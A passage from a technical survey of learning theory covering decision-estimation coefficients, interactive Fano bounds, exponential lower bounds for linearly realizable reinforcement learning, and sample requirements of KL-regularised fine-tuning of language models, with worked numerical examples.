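which is smallest at γ ≈ 1,040, where it equals about 4,800. The explicit lower bound in the previous section was 110 for the same case. The two bounds grow at the same rate in T, and differ by a factor of √(log A) and by constants.

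### A limit on information instead of a price

In the first definition the DEC subtracts the information from the loss, so theorists call it the offset DEC. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, replace the price with a strict limit. Their constrained DEC is

dec_ε(F, M₀) = min over p, max over M in F, of E_{a∼p}[L(M, a)], subject to E_{a∼p}[H²(M(a), M₀(a))] ≤ ε².

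The opponent may choose only models that can be distinguished from M₀ under p by at most ε² per round on average, and the value is the largest loss among those models. If no model qualifies, the value is zero. Here ε limits how distinguishable the models are from M₀ and is not the target accuracy. For the bandit, at least one arm i has p(i) ≤ 1/A, so the opponent can raise that arm's mean reward by Δ = ε√A within this limit. The learner then loses about ε√A per round.

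Over T rounds the information adds up to roughly T · ε². To keep the true model hidden, the opponent must hold this total below a small constant, which means a radius of about 1/√T. The lower bound is accordingly

Reg(T) ≥ T · dec_ε(F) with ε ≈ 1/√T,

again up to constants and logarithmic factors, and for the bandit it equals T · √(A/T) = √(AT). An extension of E2D reaches the same expression with the larger radius √(Est/T).

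For this bandit, minimising A/(4γ) + γε² over the penalty weight γ also gives ε√A, so the two definitions agree. In general, the offset form gives only an upper bound on the constrained one, because a penalty does not always enforce a limit. The constrained form removes the restriction on the opponent's models and yields lower bounds on average regret. They also hold if the reference model lies outside F.

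That last point needs a longer proof. An algorithm's guarantee covers only models in the class F, so it may do badly on a reference model M₀ outside F. Foster, Golowich and Han therefore select two models from F that both produce nearly the same data as M₀. They choose the first by looking at the algorithm's decisions on M₀, and the second by looking only at those decisions that would be good under the first. The usual two-point argument then applies to this pair.

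For PAC learning, where only the final decision counts, the definition uses two distributions. The learner explores with q, which determines the information, and draws its final decision from p, which determines the loss. Exploring with a decision that gives no reward therefore doesn't add to the loss.

### One good decision among 1,024

Suppose a learner has 1,024 numbered decisions. One gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and there is no noise. If the learner tries n different decisions and then makes a final guess, it identifies the good decision with probability (n + 1)/1,024, so a 50% chance requires 511 trials.

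The constrained DEC for PAC learning leads to a similar number. Let every decision have reward 0 under M₀, and let M_i be the model in which only decision i has reward 1. The two models differ only on decision i, where H² is at its maximum of 2. To rule out M_i, the learner must explore decision i with probability above ε²/2. It can do this for fewer than 2/ε² decisions, because probabilities sum to 1. With ε² = 1/T, more than 1,024 − 2T models remain. After 400 trials, more than 224 remain, so any final distribution p gives at least one of their rewarded decisions a probability below 1/224. The DEC is therefore above 0.99, and it stays close to 1 until T approaches 512. The constants in the general theorem weaken its guarantee, but the number of trials still has to grow in proportion to the number of decisions, up to logarithmic factors.

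Now add decision 0, which gives no reward but displays the number of the good decision. A learner that tries it once knows which decision is good. In the DEC, the learner puts all its exploration on decision 0. Under M_i the display shows i with certainty, while the reference model M₀ may assign any probabilities to the numbers. For ε² ≤ ½, the limit on information permits M_i only if M₀ gives the number i a probability of at least 0.56. At most one i can satisfy this, and the learner makes that i its final decision, so the DEC drops to 0.

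The class has as many models as before and only one more decision, so counting models or decisions would not have predicted the change. The information per trial did change. The display provides 10 bits, whereas the first ordinary trial provides about 0.011 bits on average. Regret also falls, from an average of about 511 lost rewards to one.

The hint does not have to be reliable. Suppose decision 0 shows the right number 10% of the time and a random number otherwise. The learner can alternate between asking for a number and testing it, and will find the right one in about 20 trials on average.

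Posterior sampling, a popular method, draws a model at random, weighted by how plausible each model is given the data, and takes the best decision under that model. Decision 0 is not the best under any model, so posterior sampling never tries it and searches through the 1,024 others instead. E2D can choose decision 0 because its min–max problem accounts for information directly. The hundreds of trials that posterior sampling needs are therefore a shortcoming of the algorithm, although they would be unavoidable without decision 0.

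Foster, Kakade and colleagues analyse intermediate kinds of feedback. If each trial reveals the reward of every arm, the DEC is of order 1/γ and regret is of order √T. For 1,024 arms and a million rounds, regret falls from about 32,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants. In another of their examples, the good arm's reward encodes the arm's index in distant decimal places. The average reward hardly changes, but one pull of the good arm is enough to recognise it, and regret is of order A, here 1,024. A measure based only on differences in average reward would not capture this, which is one reason the DEC uses the Hellinger distance between complete distributions.

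Feedback helps when it distinguishes models that call for different decisions, so more of it does not always help. Adding observations unrelated to the model does not change the DEC, and filtering or garbling the feedback never lowers it.

A lower bound therefore applies only to the kind of feedback assumed in its proof. In the 20-token example, having a person write down the correct string has the same effect as choosing decision 0, and that one answer replaces the whole search by reward queries.

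### The cost of estimation

Let T_DEC be the number of rounds that the DEC lower bound requires for a given accuracy. The results so far amount to

T_DEC ≤ required rounds ≤ T_DEC · log |F|,

up to constants and lower-order factors. The extra factor comes from Est, the cost of estimating the model. For an infinite class with d parameters, it is of order d. For linear bandits on the ball, this is the missing factor of d from the previous section, so the upper bound is right. Ordinary bandits do not need the extra log A.

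Chen and colleagues bring this cost into the lower bound with their interactive Fano method. In interactive problems, it is often impossible to keep the hard problems as far apart as the classical Fano method requires. The new method needs only a measure of luck. Draw a model M at random, and draw the data from a fixed distribution Q that has nothing to do with M; the paper calls these "ghost data". Let ρ be the probability that the algorithm's answer is good for M anyway. If s is the algorithm's success probability on real data and s is above ρ, then

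kl(s ‖ ρ) ≤ average over M of KL(P_M ‖ Q),

where P_M is the distribution of all the data that the algorithm collects under M, and kl(s ‖ ρ) is the KL divergence between two coins with success probabilities s and ρ. The inequality holds because success is an event that depends on the data, and no event can separate two distributions better than the complete data can. With 1,024 decisions, blind luck gives ρ = 1/1,024, and raising the success probability to one half takes at least 2.77 nats of information.

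The theorem also holds for other measures of divergence, and the classical methods follow from particular choices. If Q is the average of the data distributions under all models, the result is Fano's method. Using two models and the total variation distance gives Le Cam's method. The DEC lower bound follows from using a single alternative model, setting Q to the data distribution under the reference model, and replacing KL with the Hellinger distance.

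### Counting guesses

The interactive Fano method leads to a second measure of difficulty, the fractional covering number:

N_frac(F, Δ) = min over p, max over M in F, of 1 / p(decisions a with L(M, a) ≤ Δ).

The learner fixes a distribution of guesses p before seeing any data. The denominator is the probability that one guess comes within Δ of the best decision, so its inverse is the average number of guesses needed to find such a decision. The maximum over models gives the worst case for p, and the minimum over p gives the smallest such worst case. If exactly one of 1,024 decisions is good and it could be any of them, the best p is uniform and N_frac is 1,024.

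A base model is also a fixed distribution of guesses. If it gives every answer that might be correct a probability of at least 1/1,000, as in the 20-token example, then N_frac is at most 1,000.

Chen and colleagues prove that unless

T ≥ (log N_frac(F, 2Δ) − 2) / (2C),

every algorithm has, on some model, a loss of at least Δ with probability at least one half. Here C is a limit on the information from a single trial, measured by the KL divergence from a fixed reference model. For average rewards between 0 and 1 and Gaussian noise of variance 1, C is ½. In the other direction, about N_frac(F, Δ/2)/Δ² rounds are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. To see why, let the learner draw somewhat more than N_frac decisions from the best p. One of them is almost certainly near-optimal, and finding it is an ordinary bandit problem with that many arms.

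The gap between the two bounds can be exponential, because the upper bound depends on the fractional covering number N_frac and the lower bound depends on its logarithm. For a noisy bandit with 1,024 arms and Δ = 0.1, the lower bound is about 5 rounds and the upper bound is about 100,000. No formula based on N_frac alone can close this gap, because the upper bound is about right for ordinary bandits, while the lower bound has nearly the right dependence on dimension for linear bandits. N_frac also doesn't reflect the value of the revealing decision, decision 0, because guessing it is never near-optimal. The lower bound reflects that value only through C, which rises from ½ to log 1,024 if the learner gets to see the index, and the bound then falls below one trial.

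The gap doesn't affect which problems a learner can solve at all. In a structured bandit, the learner knows a class of possible reward functions and sees only noisy rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that the learner can reach every target accuracy in finitely many rounds if and only if N_frac is finite for every Δ > 0. A problem where any one of infinitely many decisions could be the only good one does not meet this condition. Any distribution of guesses gives some decisions arbitrarily little probability, so no finite number of rounds is enough for all of them.

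This characterisation depends on the rewards being noisy. For bandits without noise, Hanneke and Yang showed in 2023 that there are reward classes whose learnability can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory. Their construction relies on exact rewards, so it doesn't conflict with the result for noisy rewards.

### Combining the two measures

For many classes, Chen and colleagues get much closer bounds by combining the two measures. Under mild regularity conditions, and when one trial provides only a bounded amount of information, the required number of rounds is at least the larger of T_DEC and log N_frac. If F is convex, meaning that any mixture of models in F is also in F, the number is at most their product. The bounds evaluate N_frac at slightly different accuracies and omit logarithmic factors. Apart from these differences, the upper bound is at most the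 square of the lower bound, because the product of two numbers above 1 is at most the square of the larger one.

For 1,024 arms and an accuracy of 0.1, T_DEC is about 100,000 and log N_frac is 6.9, so their product is about 700,000, but the true order is 100,000. For linear bandits with 1,000 dimensions, T_DEC is also about 100,000, but log N_frac is of order 1,000, and the product, 100 million, is of the right order.

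log N_frac can be much smaller than log |F|. If the rewards are a concave function of d coordinates, the logarithm of the effective size of the class grows exponentially with d, while log N_frac grows roughly in proportion to d. When the learner sees a context before each decision, the logarithm of the number of policies grows in proportion to the number of contexts. For some such classes, log N_frac stays bounded even with infinitely many contexts, because a distribution of guesses can be good without specifying the best decision for every context in advance.

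If the class is not convex, the upper bound must use the DEC of the enlarged class that contains all mixtures, which may be much harder to learn. A better proof could not remove this restriction in general, because Chen and colleagues point to a class of problems with hidden states for which the required number of rounds is not polynomial in T_DEC and the logarithm of the number of policies.

### Rare failures

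Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these methods to the losses in an algorithm's worst runs. A bound on the average loss, or on failures with a fixed probability such as one half, does not show how much more data a learner needs to make failures rare. In the bandit bound of the previous section, lowering the permitted error from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the required number of queries by 3.4. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) and *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) derive bounds that include the permitted failure probability δ explicitly and apply to general interactive problems. The 2026 paper develops versions of the interactive Fano and Le Cam methods to do this, without using the DEC.

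Two other papers cover problems drawn from a known prior distribution instead of the worst problem in a class. *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (2026) bounds the tail of the loss in that setting. *Lower bounds for Bayesian CVaR in interactive problems with local differential privacy* (2026) bounds the average loss over the worst share α of outcomes when the learner sees only observations randomised to protect individuals. All four papers give more detailed lower bounds for a chosen measure of risk, but they are not meant to narrow the exponential gap.

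### What the upper bounds take for granted

The guarantees for E2D and for the algorithms of Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows the class F and that F contains the true model. The proof for E2D uses the second assumption, called realizability, twice. The opponent can choose the true model only if it is in F, and the log |F| bound on the estimation error also requires the true model to be in F.

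The guarantees also assume unlimited computation. In each round, E2D must find the best distribution over all decisions against the worst model in the class. This is easy for a few arms, but responses of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible decisions, so E2D is practical only if the class has a structure that makes the min–max problem tractable. Neither assumption weakens the lower bounds. An upper bound from this theory shows that enough information is available, but not that a practical algorithm can use it.

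## Is it enough that the function class contains the right answer?

In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, a small function class that contains the truth is enough. Suppose that F is finite and one of its functions labels every example correctly. The learner draws n random examples and returns any function that fits them all. A function that is wrong on more than a share ε of examples passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below exp(−εn). Adding up these probabilities over the whole class shows that

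n = log(|F|/δ) / ε

examples rule out every such function with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,048,576 functions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, that is 169 examples.

The 20-token task has a class of exactly this size, and 169 random strings with their scores do teach the learner to predict the score of another random string. The prediction is 0, which is right for all but one string in a million but doesn't help the learner find the string that scores 1. Supervised learning tests a function on the distribution that supplied the examples, whereas a reward learner needs accurate predictions for the responses that a good policy would give, and it doesn't know in advance which ones those are. Du, Kakade and colleagues interpret their lower bounds as a result of this mismatch between distributions in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019).

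A linear bandit avoids this difficulty because each score carries information about other actions, so roughly d²/ε² trials are enough. Tasks with several steps can be exponentially harder, even when d numbers describe the right answer exactly.

### The optimal action-value function

An episode consists of H steps. At each step the learner is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state s′. The optimal action-value function Q⋆_h(s, a) is the highest average total reward available from step h onwards to a learner that takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

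Q⋆_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + average over s′ of [max over a′ of Q⋆_{h+1}(s′, a′)],

where r_h is the average immediate reward. A learner that knows Q⋆ can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state. In the 20-token task, Q⋆ is 1 if the text so far plus the next token is the beginning of the correct string, and 0 otherwise.

Linear realizability is the assumption that

Q⋆_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h⟩ for every state and action,

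where the learner knows the feature vector φ(s, a), a list of d numbers, but not the weights θ_h. The features could be the last layer of a neural network. With H = 1 this is a linear bandit.

Results also depend on how the learner can gather data. Chen, Chi and colleagues distinguish a learner with a simulator, which can try any action in any state, from an online learner, which can reach a state only through its own actions. Du, Kakade and colleagues add a more favourable case, in which the learner knows every transition and lacks only the rewards, as in text generation.

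### A deterministic system with an exact class

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) gives a positive result for the case where transitions and rewards are deterministic and the class contains Q⋆. Even if the learner doesn't know the transitions, the number of episodes in which the paper's algorithm, optimistic constraint propagation, acts suboptimally is at most the eluder dimension of the class.

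The eluder dimension is the length of the longest list of state-action pairs, each labeled with its step, in which every pair is independent of those before it. A pair is independent of the earlier ones if two functions in the class agree on all the earlier pairs but differ on this one, so the earlier values don't determine its value. The eluder dimension is 1,048,575 for the 1,048,576 reward functions with a single correct string, because the reward of an untried string can't be predicted until only one candidate is left. If the reward is the share of matching tokens, the class has the same size but an eluder dimension of at most 20. For linear functions with d features and separate weights for each step, the eluder dimension is at most dH.

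The algorithm keeps all functions that fit its observations and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. If the earlier data determined the value of every step in an episode, the algorithm acted optimally throughout. Otherwise, it acted optimally after the last step whose value was undetermined, so it can now compute that step's exact value from the reward and the value of the next state. This adds one pair to the list of independent pairs, whose length cannot exceed the eluder dimension. Wen and Van Roy also prove a matching lower bound: for any eluder dimension K, every algorithm acts suboptimally in at least K episodes on some problem.

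They contrast this with exploration by random actions. In their example, N states form a chain and each episode has N steps. One action moves right, the other moves left, and only the last state gives a reward. With 21 states, a learner that acts at random needs 2²⁰, or about a million, episodes on average to find the reward. Optimistic constraint propagation acts suboptimally in at most 21 × 2 × 21 = 882 episodes, even with no prior knowledge of the values, so the million episodes are due to random exploration and not to an information-theoretic limit.

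The positive result uses exact values and the absence of noise. The hard instances below each remove part of these assumptions.

### Nearly linear values

Du, Kakade and colleagues start from a binary tree in which one leaf earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. This is the 20-token task extended to a general length H, and the learner has to search the leaves one by one. They then add features that make the task look low-dimensional.

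In d dimensions, at most d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to each other. However, there is room for exponentially many vectors that are nearly perpendicular. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, N unit vectors can have inner products of at most ξ in size as soon as

d ≥ 8 · log N / ξ².

Each node of the tree gets one of these vectors as its feature, and θ_h is the vector of the one node at level h that leads to the reward. The linear prediction ⟨φ, θ_h⟩ is then 1 for that node and between −ξ and ξ for all the others, whose true value is 0. Q⋆ is therefore linear up to an error of ξ. So are the values under every other policy, because they too are zero at all but one node of each level.

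For strings of 1,000 binary tokens and ξ = 0.1, about 555,000 features are enough. If the values were exactly linear in these features, the algorithm of Wen and Van Roy would act suboptimally in at most about 555 million episodes. With the error of 0.1, any algorithm needs on the order of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, because a score of 0 still rules out only one string. In the exact case, each wrong string's score would be its small inner product with θ, and 555,000 such scores without noise would be enough to solve for θ. The approximation error replaces all of these scores with 0, which removes the information about θ.

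Their theorem gives a lower bound of

min{2^H, exp(dξ²/16)} trajectories, up to a constant,

for finding a policy within ½ of the best with probability 0.9. It holds with two actions, deterministic rewards and transitions that the learner knows. A similar bound holds if each transition probability and each average reward is linear up to an error of ξ. This condition on transitions is weak, since small errors in the probabilities of very many next states can add up. If the total error over all next states is small, polynomially many samples are enough, meaning a number bounded by a fixed power of quantities such as d, H and 1/ε.

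How small the error must be depends on the gap Δ, the smallest difference in value between a best action and one that is not best. Du, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems*, show that in deterministic systems the threshold is

ξ ≈ Δ / √(eluder dimension),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Below it, their algorithm finds the optimal policy with a number of trajectories proportional to the eluder dimension. It predicts a value by least squares when its data allow an accurate prediction, and otherwise explores further along that branch. A similar result holds with noisy rewards, at a polynomial cost that includes a factor of 1/Δ². Above the threshold, the number of trajectories can be exponential. For 10,000 linear features and a gap of 1, the threshold is about 0.01.

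The square root comes from the way linear predictions combine errors. A fit to about d well-chosen points can magnify an error of ξ at those points to about √d · ξ elsewhere. The prediction still identifies the best action if the magnified error is well below the gap.

A learner that accepts a larger shortfall can avoid needing exponentially many queries. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) surveys earlier results for the case where every policy's values are linear in d features, up to an error of ξ. It reports that polynomially many queries to a simulator are enough to come within order √d · ξ of the best value, but that coming within order ξ can take exponentially many. In supervised learning, by contrast, polynomially many examples are enough to come close to the best linear classifier,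 even if no linear classifier is exactly right.

### An exactly linear policy

Language-model training usually adjusts a policy directly, so one might assume only that the policy class contains an optimal policy. This assumption is much weaker than knowing the form of Q⋆ exactly, and Du, Kakade and colleagues show that learning under it can still require exponentially many samples.

Their simplest example uses a single feature, which is +1 for one token and −1 for the other. The policy has one weight per position, whose sign determines the token, so in the 20-token task, 20 signs specify the correct string. This policy is optimal in every state, even after a mistake, because every continuation then earns 0. The class contains an optimal policy with no approximation error, but the learner still has to search about a million strings.

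In supervised learning, a clear margin between the classes makes linear classification easier, so Du, Kakade and colleagues construct a harder example with a margin between the best action and the other one. They first choose leaf rewards that make the same action uniquely best in every state, then raise the reward of one hidden leaf to 1. This changes the best action in at most one state per level. The features come from a large set of vectors on a sphere, chosen so that a plane can separate any one of them from all the others. A linear rule can therefore represent the exception wherever it occurs. Finding a policy within ¼ of the best with probability 0.9 still requires on the order of min{2^H, 2^d} trajectories, even though the best action's value exceeds the other's by at least 1/(2 · min{H, d}).

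Expert demonstrations remove this difficulty. If the optimal policy is linear, learning to imitate it is a supervised problem that needs only polynomially many samples. In the 20-token task, one demonstration is enough.

### Exactly linear values with noise

Weisz and colleagues answered an open question by showing that exact linearity of Q⋆ is not enough when rewards are noisy, even if the learner has a simulator and all transitions are deterministic.

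In the construction, each of k actions has a unit vector v_a, and these vectors are nearly perpendicular. One hidden action a⋆ is always best. Playing it earns a reward and ends the episode. Any other action leads one level down a tree, unless it repeats an earlier action, in which case the episode ends without a reward.

If Q⋆ is exactly linear, the value of a wrong action must depend slightly on the inner product of its vector with that of a⋆. This dependence could reveal the hidden action, as in the noise-free case above. Weisz and colleagues prevent this by delaying the reward, so that the value of a wrong action comes entirely from the reward for playing a⋆ at the next step. A learner that never tries a⋆ receives nothing until the last step, where the reward is 0 or 1. The chance of a 1 is tiny because the values shrink by a constant factor at each level.

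With inner products of at most 0.1, this factor is about 4.5. After 20 steps, the chance of a 1 for a wrong action is at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, although the hidden action is better than the others by at least 0.3 at the first step. With 22,000 features, there are about 9 × 10¹¹ actions, and any learner that picks the right first action at least 72% of the time needs over 60 billion queries on average in the worst case. The general rate is

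min{exp(Ω(d)), Ω(2^H)},

where Ω hides constants. The construction needs a number of actions that is exponential in d. Weisz and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound holds with a fixed number of actions.

The same paper also analyses a natural algorithm that fits the last step by least squares, uses the result to fit the step before, and continues back to the start. Errors grow by a factor of about √(2d) per step, so the algorithm's guarantee requires roughly H⁵(2d)^(H+1)/ε² queries, which is also exponential in H.

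### Random transitions and a constant gap

The construction of Weisz and colleagues relies on differences in value between actions that become exponentially small near the end of the episode. If the gap between the best action and the others is constant, a learner with a simulator avoids the problem. It estimates values at the last step to within half the gap, which is accurate enough to identify the best actions there exactly. No error then passes to the previous step, so the learner can work backwards using polynomially many simulator queries.

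Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, show that an online learner cannot rely on this. Their hard instance, the "leaking complete graph", has a state for each action and again uses nearly perpendicular vectors. Taking an ordinary action a₂ in state a₁ leads to state a₂ with probability

⟨v(a₁), v(a₂)⟩ + 1/3,

which lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Otherwise the episode reaches a terminal state where nothing more can be learned. The hidden action a⋆ is best in every non-terminal state and leads to the terminal state at once. Q⋆ is exactly linear, and every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least 1/24.

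The learner gets information about a⋆ only by playing it or by reaching the last step without falling into the terminal state. With 20 steps, the chance of reaching the last step is at most 2⁻¹⁹, or one in 524,288. With about 4,000 features, the construction has roughly a million actions, so guessing a⋆ is similarly unlikely. The learner needs 2^Ω(min{d, H}) samples to come within 0.05 of the best value, even if it has to succeed only 10% of the time.

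Wang, Wang and Kakade also give conditions that rule this out. One requires a policy's average squared loss to be at most a constant times the square of its average loss, which limits how concentrated the loss can be in rare states. Under this condition, exact linearity and a constant gap, a polynomial number of trajectories is enough, however many actions there are.

### Conditions that restore polynomial rates

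Other conditions concern how much a learner can infer from its data about states it has not visited. One is a small eluder dimension, although Wen and Van Roy's guarantee also requires a deterministic system. Jiang and colleagues introduced another in 2017, low Bellman rank, which allows random transitions.

The Bellman error of a candidate f for Q⋆ at step h is the average difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation when f replaces Q⋆ and the learner takes the action that f rates highest. This average depends on the policy that brought the learner to step h. At each step, the errors form a matrix with one row per policy and one column per candidate, and the Bellman rank is the highest rank among these matrices. Q⋆ has an error of 0 in every row. With a Bellman rank of M, a suitable set of M policies is enough to identify every candidate with a non-zero error at a given step,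 because all other rows are linear combinations of their rows. The number of samples needed is polynomial in M, H, 1/ε, log |F| and the number of actions. Du, Kakade and colleagues list tasks with few hidden states and linear systems with quadratic costs among those with a bounded Bellman rank.

For the 20-token task, this matrix at the last step is close to an identity matrix with 524,288 rows, one for each string of 19 tokens. Each wrong candidate makes an error only on its own string, so the rank is about half a million. But some matrix of rank about 10,500 differs from the identity by at most 0.1 in every entry. Du, Kakade and colleagues base their construction on this large gap between the rank of an identity matrix and the rank needed to approximate it.

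Bilinear classes generalise Bellman rank by allowing other measures of error, as long as an inner product controls the error, with one vector depending on the policy that collects the data and the other on the candidate. The DEC is small for such classes. They include tasks in which both Q⋆ and the value of a state under optimal play are linear in known features, but linearity of Q⋆ alone is not enough.

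Coverability depends on the environment and not on the function class. Let Pr_h(s, a | π) be the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. Then

coverability = min over μ, max over π, h, s and a, of Pr_h(s, a | π) / μ_h(s, a),

where μ consists of one fixed distribution for each step. The best μ gives each pair a probability proportional to the highest probability with which any policy visits it. Coverability is therefore equal to the sum of these highest probabilities over all pairs, at the step where the sum is largest. It never exceeds the number of states times the number of actions, but it can be much smaller if no policy can reach most states reliably.

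If coverability is small, a learner can't keep discovering regions that its earlier data missed. Suppose also that the class is complete, meaning that inserting any of its functions into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives another function in the class. Regret over T episodes then grows at most like

H · √(coverability · T · log |F|),

apart from logarithmic factors.

Text has poor coverability because, for every string, there is a policy that always produces it. In the 20-token task, coverability is 1,048,576. Restricting the policies can reduce it. If no policy gives any response more than 1,000 times its probability under the base model, coverability is at most 1,000, because the base model can serve as the fixed distribution. The coverage coefficient bounds the same kind of ratio only for the optimal policy.

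### Which hard instances apply to text

In text generation, the learner knows where each token leads, can return to any prefix, and can request a score for any complete response. The following table applies these facts to the four main constructions. The bounds omit constants.

| What the class guarantees | Lower bound | What else the construction needs | Does it apply to text? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
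| Q⋆ is linear up to an error ξ (Du, Kakade and colleagues) | min{2^H, exp(dξ²/16)} | Two actions | Yes |
| The optimal policy is exactly linear, with a margin (Du, Kakade and colleagues) | min{2^H, 2^d} | Two actions | Yes |
| Q⋆ is exactly linear (Weisz and colleagues) | min{exp(Ω(d)), Ω(2^H)} | Noisy last-step rewards, exponentially many actions, unknown transitions | No |
| Q⋆ is exactly linear, with a constant gap (Wang, Wang and Kakade) | 2^Ω(min{d, H}) | Random transitions, no return to earlier states, exponentially many actions | No |

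The instance of Wang, Wang and Kakade does not carry over to language models because it requires that the learner be unable to reach the last step. A learner that can return to any prefix can continue from there as often as it likes. The instance of Weisz and colleagues already has deterministic transitions, but a learner that knows them could identify the hidden action without requesting a single reward, because it is the only action that ends the episode at the first step. Even if the transitions were unknown, the explicit bound from this construction could not exceed about 7,000 queries when the actions are a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

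If Q⋆ is exactly linear and the only reward is an outcome reward, no exponential lower bound can hold for text. Nothing follows the last token, so Q⋆ there equals the average reward of the finished response. For each length, the average reward is therefore linear in d known features. The learner can treat each length as a separate linear bandit, which takes about d²/ε² reward queries per length, regardless of the gap or the vocabulary size. Finding the best response from the estimated weights may take a lot of computation, but it needs no more reward data.

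The first two instances remain hard when the transitions are known. They also remain hard if each complete response counts as one action, and later work extended the bound for nearly linear values to single-step bandits, so the difficulty is not specific to multi-step learning. Splitting a response into tokens does not remove it either.

The effect of the approximation error depends strongly on its size. With 4,096 features, the formula above gives about 780 million nearly perpendicular candidate vectors for an error of 0.2, but only 167 for an error of 0.1, which is fewer than the 4,096 available from exactly perpendicular vectors. The formula therefore provides no evidence of an exponential barrier at this width when the error is 0.1 or less. The guarantee of Du, Lee and colleagues requires an error below roughly 0.016 for a gap of 1, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For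 errors between roughly 0.016 and 0.1, the two results leave it uncertain how much data is needed.

Du, Kakade and colleagues argue that their examples are not pathological, because randomly chosen features almost always produce a hard instance on the binary tree. They also point out that the bounds apply to any larger class containing the linear functions, including neural networks. But random features place related responses no closer together than unrelated ones, while developers train a network's features to capture these relations. Also, only one leaf of the tree has a reward. So although the bounds show that neither a good fit to Q⋆ nor a policy class containing an optimal policy can by itself guarantee efficient learning, they don't establish that a typical fine-tuning task is this hard.

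In the surviving instances, the learner also has no reason to prefer one string over another before it sees any rewards. If it knew that the base model gives the correct string a probability of at least 1/1,000, it could rule out most strings, even if the features were uninformative.

The two excluded constructions become relevant again when a language model acts on an outside system. If that system is a program running in a sandbox, the learner may be able to restore an earlier state, which is equivalent to having a simulator. In a conversation with a person, the learner can't restore an earlier state and the replies are random, so a constant gap and an exactly linear Q⋆ no longer rule out needing exponentially many samples in the worst case.

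## How many rewards or human comparisons does KL-regularised fine-tuning need?

In the hard instances that carry over to text, a learner may have to put nearly all its probability on one string that it had no reason to favour. A KL penalty relaxes this demand, because the policy that maximises the regularised objective J_β stays near the base model. The penalty also changes how quickly the data requirement grows with the target accuracy. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved that for ε below 1/256 and η = 1/β above 4, every algorithm needs, on some problem, at least on the order of

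min{ η · log N / ε, log N / ε² } reward queries

to come within ε of the best value of J_β. Here N is the covering number of the reward class, the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them on all prompts and responses. For a finite class, it is at most |F|.

With log N = 1,000, η = 10 and ε = 0.001, the first expression is 10 million and the second is 1 billion, ignoring constants. Without a KL penalty, only the second applies.

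### Why the penalty saves reward queries

The hard problems in the proof have M prompts with two responses each, and the base model gives each response probability ½. On each prompt, one response has an average reward of ½ and the other ½ + c, but the learner doesn't know which is which. There are 2^M such reward functions, so log N is about 0.69 · M. As in Assouad's lemma, the learner faces a separate yes-or-no question for each prompt. Each score is 0 or 1, and answering one question takes on the order of 1/c² scores, with or without the KL penalty.

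The penalty changes how much the learner loses if it can't answer. A learner that knows nothing about a prompt leaves both probabilities at one half. Its loss on that prompt, measured by J_β, is

(1/η) · log cosh(ηc/2), where cosh(u) = (eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ)/2.

The loss from a gap of c is about ηc²/8 if ηc is small and about c/2 if ηc is large. Without a penalty, it is exactly c/2. A loss of 0.001 therefore requires a gap of only 0.002 without a penalty, but a gap of 0.028 with η = 10, which is much easier to detect. For a loss of ε, the number of scores per prompt, 1/c², is η/(8ε) when the loss is ηc²/8 and 1/(4ε²) when it is c/2.

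The square in ηc²/8 comes from the curvature of the KL term. Near its maximum, J_β falls roughly in proportion to the square of the error in the policy, and the policy changes smoothly with errors in the estimated rewards. Suppose one response has a reward 0.1 higher than the other and β is 0.1, so the optimal policy gives it a probability of 73%. If the learner overestimates the gap by 0.02, it gives the response 77%, and J_β falls 0.00037 below its maximum. If it overestimates the gap by 0.01, J_β falls by about 0.0001, roughly a quarter as much.

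Zhao, Ye and colleagues prove the general version. If Δ is the error in the estimated reward, the loss is at most

η · average of Δ²,

where the average is over a policy computed from rewards between the true and the estimated ones. After n well-spread scores, the average of Δ² is about log N / n, so a loss of ε takes about η · log N / ε scores. A learner without a penalty simply picks the response with the highest estimate. A tiny error can then reverse its choice, so its loss can be as large as the error itself, about √(log N / n), which leads to 1/ε².

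The constants matter when interpreting the figure of 10 million. For log N = 1,000, the hard family has 1,443 prompts. The constant in the proof is 1/2,048, so the proof shows only that at least about 7,000 queries are needed. A simple learner that tries both responses equally often and then tilts the base model by the estimated rewards needs about 1.8 million queries for an average loss of 0.001. A learner that uses the same estimates to maximise raw reward needs about 42 million in the worst case.

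### The matching algorithm and its coverage condition

To match the 1/ε rate, Zhao, Ye and colleagues use an algorithm with two stages. The learner

1. samples m responses from the base model, fits a reward function to their scores, and tilts the base model by the fitted rewards,
2. samples n responses from the resulting policy, fits the reward function again to all m + n scores, and tilts the base model by the new fit.

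If the rewards have a fixed range, m of order η²D² · log N and n of order η · log N / ε are enough. The number D² measures how well scores on the base model's responses determine the rewards of all other responses. For any two reward functions in the class, their squared difference on any single response is at most D² times their average squared difference over the base model's responses. With d linear features, D² is of order d if the base model covers all directions of the feature space well.

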